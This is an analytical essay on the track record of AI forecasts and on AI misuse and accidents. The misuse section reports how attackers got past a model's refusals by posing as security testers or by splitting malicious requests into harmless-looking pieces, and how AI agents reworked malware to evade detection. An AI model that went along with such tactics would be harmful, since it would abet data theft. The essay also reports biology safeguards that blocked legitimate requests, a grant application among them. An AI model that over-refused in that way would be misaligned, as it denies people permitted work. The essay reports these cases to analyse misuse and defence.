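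Expertise in building AI may not include skill at predicting it. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". A specialist in training methods knows which problems have recently become easier, but the arrival date also depends on chip supply, investment and politics, which the specialist may understand no better than an economist or a careful newspaper reader. The contradictory answers to the two forms of the HLMI question also suggest that many respondents have little practice with probabilities. Superforecasters have that practice, but they earned their reputations on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting when events like AGI will happen.

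AI Impacts accepts that the survey answers aren't reliable predictions, but defends collecting them because every policy rests on a guess about the future, usually an unstated one, and many informed guesses are often better than the decision-maker's own. This is a sensible reason to run the surveys, but a weak reason to plan around the year 2047. Researchers can be very wrong even about their own subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites the December 2024 round, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

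## How past forecasts have turned out

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Early forecasters expected it far too soon, but in the past few years most forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

### The founders' deadlines

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that machines can do, so Simon was still wrong about what machines would be able to do.

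Other early predictions fared no better:

| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 |
| I. J. Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain will take 13 to 30 years | 1989 |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines will cause an explosion of scientific progress | 1978 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | A machine far surpassing any person intellectually is more likely than not | 2000 |
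| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved | "Within a generation" |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | The machine of his 1965 prediction will arrive around 1994, give or take ten years | 2004 |

Good, a mathematician and codebreaker, was more careful than most. In 1959 he gave a range of dates for the artificial brain on the assumption that it would arrive within a hundred years, which he thought only more likely than not. His ranges were still too narrow, and between 1962 and 1970 the wait he expected grew from 16 years to 24.

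Some early researchers were optimistic partly because they believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, but it could only play chess.

Minsky, another founder of the field, probably never made the forecast he is best known for. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life* magazine, quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He described watching the robot search a row of offices, but one of its developers said the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Minsky later claimed to have shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that AI would take between four and four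 hundred years. The earliest evidence of this that Muehlhauser could find dates from 1981, so nobody knows what Minsky believed in 1970. Minsky did make the 1967 prediction, and it failed on any ordinary meaning of "generation".

Their colleagues were less optimistic. In the 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

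### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Famous mistakes are poor evidence about forecasters in general. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) started with a broader collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and kept the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong then reduced each to a single year, using the middle of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median if several experts had answered together.

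The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that AGI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, made in 21 of the 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that newer predictions probably had the same flaws as the failed ones. They had reason to expect this in theory, because people develop good judgement on tasks that they repeat often and get quick feedback on, and nobody gets feedback on the date of AGI for decades.

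The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the pair had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not who they were. The 62 "expert" predictions were those that relied on expert authority, so an AI researcher who gave a detailed argument could count as a non-expert. Good, Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' actual fields:

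| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though each is small. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or because people who expect it soon are more likely to become AGI researchers. Every group except "others" still favors a date about 20 years away.

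For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results, and statements that weren't about general AI, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65 in total. The median predicted date stayed at 2030. All six predictions from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time (one half to the sixth power). AI's founders were therefore probably unusually optimistic, at least in public. Predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits. AI Impacts also found that surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are keener to publish them.

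The argument from failed predictions also has a flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the twelve predictions have failed: all three from 1980, two from 1990 and one from 2000. The failed predictions average about 17 years, compared with 20 for the whole set, because shorter predictions fail sooner. This difference appears even though people made the same three predictions each time. So if failed predictions look like the full set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the newer predictions must differ from the old ones.

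### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

A popular explanation for optimistic dates is that forecasters hope to live forever. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, noticed that some of her colleagues expected to upload their minds into computers shortly before they would otherwise die. In a 1993 talk, she compared such predictions with the years in which the forecasters would turn 70. The dates matched, but she didn't keep the data. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium, Kevin Kelly later turned the idea into a law named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

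Armstrong and Sotala tested whether people predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts tested whether older forecasters predicted shorter waits. If people predicted AI for their final years, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about 50 years and a 70-year-old about 10, so age and expected wait should have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

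These tests count against the law for human-level AI, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* allows that it might hold for mind uploading, which would save lives more directly than human-level AI would. Kelly's version is also weaker than the one Armstrong and Sotala tested, because it holds only that most hopeful predictions fall within the forecaster's lifetime. Any healthy 40-year-old who predicts human-level AI in 20 years fits that version, whether or not the prediction comes from wishful thinking.

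### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for doing it well. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

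One such miss proves little, since about one in every 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. But later forecasts missed in the same direction:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
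| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, August 2025) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. The median researcher expected a wait of about 30 years, but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem after 21 months. In November, VentureBeat reported, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used that hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because a proof would need new insight and not just more work. They added that its age suggested it probably wouldn't be solved soon.

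Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

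The time-horizon forecast shows a more ordinary kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of December, while the superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3. The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, roughly the average since 2019. At the faster pace since 2023, the horizon would have reached nearly six hours by the end of December. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

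Todd attributes many of his own errors to the same difficulty of choosing which trend to extend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a model's score has doubled from 2% to 4%, a comparable gain from 10% would take it to about 20%, not 12%.

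In October 2026 Todd compared how well different groups had predicted AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

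This ranking deserves some weight, because Todd includes his own failures and many of the questions had numerical answers. But it covers a single period of unusually fast progress. Anyone who tended to expect rapid change would have scored well on nearly every question, so a dozen correct answers are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent successes would be. The same people might do worst if progress slowed.

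Forecasters did better in other comparisons. In the survey that Epoch AI graded for 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but they underestimated the score on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, predicting 88% when the best score was 81%. Many of these respondents shared the AI safety community's views, so they may have expected faster progress than the groups Todd compared.

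An earlier analysis for Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users competing for money had underestimated progress on benchmarks. But soon after ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. The researchers' record looked respectable in 2023 but poor by late 2026.

### Grading AI 2027

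*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it makes so many numerical predictions with dates attached. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated how fast each measure had progressed relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

The scenario's predictions were much more accurate for some measures than for others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Time horizons grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which curve is used as the prediction. The lower figure uses the team's originally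 published curve, which contained an error, and the higher one uses a curve that their model actually produced.

The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories of prediction, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. Across individual predictions, the mean was 0.75 and the median was 0.84. They were grading their own work, but the method they preferred gave the lower scores. By July 2026, newer data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 0.75, and Todd, citing the group's August update, puts the range at 0.7 to 0.9.

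These grades can be turned back into dates. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and had AI go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, or roughly 21 to 33 months later. Dividing those waits by the pace gives the following periods:

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.9 | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |

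Even at the slowest of these paces, superintelligence would arrive only about a year and a half later than in the scenario, if the pace holds and the later steps are as easy as the scenario assumes. The grades don't test either condition. They mostly cover the period before the most disputed part of the scenario, in which AI starts speeding up its own development.

On some measures, *AI 2027* was too cautious. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then.

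### Forecasts that were too fast

Some recent forecasts have instead expected progress too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton was thinking mainly of reading scans, which is only part of the job. Forecasters can make the same mistake about any occupation if they assume that a machine that can do its most distinctive task can do the whole job.

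Brooks quotes a 2019 article that recounts several of Elon Musk's predictions about Tesla's cars. In 2015 Musk expected "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, and in 2017 that people would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. In 2019 he promised that by the next year there would be a million cars that needed no attention from the driver. Brooks predicted that there would be no truly driverless Tesla taxis on ordinary streets at the end of 2020, and he was right. Even Chris Urmson, who later spoke of 30 to 50 years, had once hoped that his son wouldn't need a driving licence by 2020.

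Musk also said in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. He did not say how this would be tested, but GPT-5, released in 2025, scored zero for long-term memory storage on the Hendrycks measure, an ability every healthy adult has.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people, with 21 of the predictions made in 2016 or later. The list can't show how often predictions fail, because it leaves out the ones that came true. It also includes a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave the date only as the most likely one.

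Forecasts of modest economic effects have held up so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report some signs of lower employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but say that any effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. They also asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast annual economic growth in the years to 2030. The median forecast in every group was 2.5%, compared with official and private forecasts of around 2%. It is too early to judge the 2.5% forecast, or the suggestion by Anthropic's Dario Amodei in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years.

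People who predict little economic change are usually right in the early years of a technology, so their success so far doesn't show that they would recognise a turning point. People have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests that a computer can grade, and to overestimate how soon it would take over jobs that involve rare cases, physical surroundings or responsibility for someone's safety. But customers started paying for AI sooner than most forecasters expected.

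### Why this record can't validate a date for AGI

Calibration means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, so checking it requires many forecasts. Forecasters have made plenty about benchmarks one or two years ahead, but skill at those may not carry over to dating AGI. Predicting next year's FrontierMath score mostly requires choosing the right trend, while dating AGI also requires knowing what level of ability is enough, whether another discovery is needed and how governments will react. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI or to long-range questions. A search for systematic evidence on long-range forecasters in general, published on the blog Cold Takes, found mainly that their records are hard to judge.

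Some forecasts have flaws that are visible before the outcome is known. After the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Those answers are inconsistent, since the longer period includes the shorter one. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people questions about AI and had them give ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at least half of them would miss the answer, whatever it was.

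The record of AGI forecasts is also lopsided. Everyone can agree that Good's predicted date of 1978 was too early, but nobody can show that a forecast was too late until people agree that AGI has arrived, and they don't. So every AGI forecast that has been clearly settled so far was too early, which would be true whether AGI is one year away or a hundred. Forecasts about claims of AGI are easier to check. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast by the journalist Kevin Roose that at least one AI company would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. Greg Brockman's announcement of "the AGI era" arguably fulfilled that forecast, but it didn't settle any forecast of when AGI itself would arrive.

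Even if everyone agreed on whether AGI had arrived, the outcome would be limited evidence about which forecasters were better. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030, another gives it 10%, and a reader starts out trusting them equally. If AGI arrives by then, the reader should be 75% confident that the first forecaster has the better model, because that forecaster gave the event three times the probability. If it doesn't arrive, that confidence should fall only from 50% to about 44% (0.7 divided by 1.6), which leaves little reason to prefer either forecaster.

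## How people can do harm with current AI

Someone who wants to do harm can use an AI system that is very good at only one part of the job and do the rest themselves, such as collecting a ransom or handling laboratory equipment. Once a developer has trained a model that can find flaws in software, thousands of copies can search thousands of programs at once for little more than the cost of the computing time. A malicious user supplies the harmful aim and usually arranges the access the model needs, so whether harm follows depends mostly on the model's ability and the safeguards.

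The evidence is much stronger for some harms than for others:

| Field | Has happened | Shown in tests | Only argued for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Data theft from thousands of organisations | High scores on hacking tests | Long shutdowns of essential services |
| Fraud | Scams and fake identities made with AI | | AI as the main cause of rising losses |
| Cryptography | Nothing publicly known | Weaknesses in algorithms now in use | Mass decryption of private data |
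| Biology | Nothing publicly known | Far better answers from novices on computer tasks | An AI-assisted epidemic |

### Software flaws and the PHP emergency

Current models are well suited to cyberattacks because the work is mostly reading and writing code, and attackers can quickly tell whether an attempt has worked. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number exploited rose from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. However, most of these flaws probably existed before AI found them, and once someone reports a flaw, its owner can fix it.

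In October, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). The flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. News of them leaked before a fix was ready. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fixes came out. Whoever made that attempt may have heard about the flaws early or found them independently, with or without AI.

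PHP's developers warned the public about two critical flaws on 20 October. That day, eSecurity Planet's *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near* (2026) gave their severity as 9.2 out of 10. The developers released fixes the next day, but by then several security firms had seen attempts to exploit the flaws and sample attack code was circulating, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Many operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked.

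The damage seems to have been small. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK. Two days after the fixes, details of another PHP flaw that could let attackers run commands became public, and PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

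### Break-ins with a model doing most of the work

AI helped defenders find the flaws in the PHP case, but attackers have used it too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the break-ins succeeded.

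The attackers got past Claude's refusals by posing as a security firm testing defences. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. That percentage doesn't show how much the attackers needed Claude, since the remaining 10% to 20% could include the decisions that the rest of the operation depended on.

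Some later cases were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including these:

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Group with suspected links to Russian intelligence | More than 20, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Drone makers' email, and over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency |
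| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Thousands, through one software supplier | The supplier's customers' data |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 | Students' personal data and citizens' records |
| One French-speaking political activist | Parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records that included political opinions |

People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, but AI agents did much of the work in between, and did it quickly. One of the ShinyHunters break-ins went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. None of these attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, so the thefts required less ability than the best current systems have.

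Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks. The activist's campaign supports this better than the students' does, because one of the students had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026 and found that technical skill no longer separated the most dangerous users from the rest. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

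This evidence shows that the harm is real, but not how much of it AI caused. It comes from one company, which can see only its own users and chose to publish its most notable cases. ShinyHunters was also known for large thefts, so its affiliates would probably have stolen some of this data anyway, and nobody can rerun the attacks without AI to measure the difference.

The cases also show how safeguards fail. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but it did worse when the user split the work into small pieces that looked harmless.

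### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud requires less ability than hacking. A scammer mainly needs fluent, patient conversation, which language models have been able to hold for years, and AI makes each conversation cheaper. Suppose one conversation in a hundred ends with a victim sending $1,000, so each is worth $10 on average. A scammer who pays someone $15 per conversation loses money. If a chatbot costs 50 cents per conversation, the same scam makes an average profit of $9.50 on each one, which gives the scammer a strong incentive to start thousands more.

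Anthropic (2025) described a chatbot for romance scams, a service that created synthetic identities, and an online shop for stolen payment cards, all built with AI. Its 2026 cases include a network of fake dating apps. In another case, criminals sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and stole their account details.

Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, a quarter more than the year before, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. Almost $3 billion of that went to impostors, such as people pretending to be from a bank or a government office. These totals include fraud committed without AI, and many victims never report their losses. The totals are therefore weak evidence that AI is driving the increase, although individual cases leave no doubt that criminals use it.

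### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

A narrow ability in cryptography can have wide consequences, because banks, governments and messaging services rely on many of the same algorithms. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they have always existed.

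Both companies said that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

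American officials sounded less united. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the same agency, reported no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true, because ordinary users are fairly safe for now if only a few people know about a weakness, but a government that must keep secrets for decades still has to worry that an adversary will store its encrypted messages today and read them after finding the same weakness.

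How long the public stays safe depends on who else can make the discovery. Two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could too, and the companies note in their joint statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Johnson (2026) reads the statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent, though the companies still want everyone to switch faster (*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

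### Biology

Many researchers fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, but the largest laboratory trial so far found little benefit for beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

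AI did seem to help a little. The group with AI got further through nearly every stage, and Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

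Models of the same generation made a large difference on computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. The study had only 57 participants and involved no laboratory work. The two results are consistent if the models provided plenty of biological knowledge but beginners couldn't turn it into working experiments.

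Developers have had to decide on safeguards without waiting for better trials. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4, one of the models in Hong's trial, had reached a risk threshold, so it released the model with stricter protections, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025). This was a precaution and doesn't show that the model had reached the threshold. One of the company's own trials had used groups of only eight to ten people, who spent up to two days writing a plan, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

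Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached only the lower threshold. Anthropic was less sure about Claude Mythos 5, which it also kept below the higher threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

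The null result from 2025 can't settle the matter for these newer models because they are more capable and Hong's participants were beginners. A trained team can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about current ones, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported*.

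Anthropic's decisions don't prove the opposite either, because they rest largely on its own tests and judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, points out that most of the case for keeping that model below the higher threshold depends on people finding its strategic judgement, ideas and technical advice inadequate. A larger version of Hong's trial with a current model would be more informative, at least about beginners.

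Misuse is hard to recognise. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) reported that Anthropic had broken up attempts to develop biological weapons. But Anthropic said it couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (Slashdot, 2026). In one case, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus could become more dangerous, work that could also lead to better vaccines.

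Safeguards can also be too strict and block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology requests by about 85% because so many had been false alarms. Anthropic kept its restrictions on riskier subjects such as virology.

### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could ban the accounts in these cases because it controls access to Claude. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control and can't recall the copies people download. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't watch for misuse, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

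Banning a user from an AI model does not always stop the harm. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Closing the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not disable the finished platform, because it runs on a local model.

Developers can try to remove a dangerous ability before they publish a model. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.5 points), probably because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which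 Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone who has the missing material could also try to restore the ability by training the model on it.

The best downloadable models have tended to trail the best closed ones by some months. That gives defenders time to prepare, but it also means that blocking a dangerous use of a closed model may only postpone it. Downloadable models also have defensive uses. A hospital, for instance, can use one to check its own software for flaws without sending the code to an outside company.

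### Where defenders gain

A newly found flaw helps whoever acts on it first, and defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own code before releasing it, and a single fix can protect everyone who installs it. AI developers can add to this head start by limiting who can use their strongest models. Anthropic gives only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, and uses the model's abilities in a security product for business customers.

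Finding flaws faster doesn't make people install fixes faster. If the owners of a million vulnerable servers update 95% of them within a week, 50,000 remain vulnerable, and an attacker with cheap copies of a model can try them all. Attackers can also adapt faster. The group with suspected Russian links had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer recognised it, so each new detection protected defenders for less time. AI therefore helps defenders most where one fix reaches everybody automatically, as with a self-updating web browser, and least where thousands of owners each have to act.

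## How current AI does harm that nobody intended

AI can do harm without a malicious user. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had founded the study of control systems, explained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) how a machine could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. He rejected the common belief that people can always control a machine because they made it.

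Wiener warned that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. He also warned that it pursues the goal they gave it, which may not be the one they had in mind. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If people can't interfere with a machine once it starts, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

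The harm from such a mistake is roughly

harm = damage per hour × hours until someone stops it

Even a machine that isn't intelligent can ruin its owner in minutes if it works very fast, and a slow one can do as much damage if nobody notices for years.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because of old computer code. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, based on an investigation by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

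Knight was updating the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the setting that had once turned on the old code, so it turned that code back on in the eighth server. The old code split large orders into small ones, and a counter was supposed to stop it once it had traded enough shares. But Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept sending orders. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

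Staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but employees generally didn't read messages of that type. Once trading began, they searched for the fault while the system kept running. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too.

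Knight lost about $10 million a minute. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

### The Dutch childcare benefits

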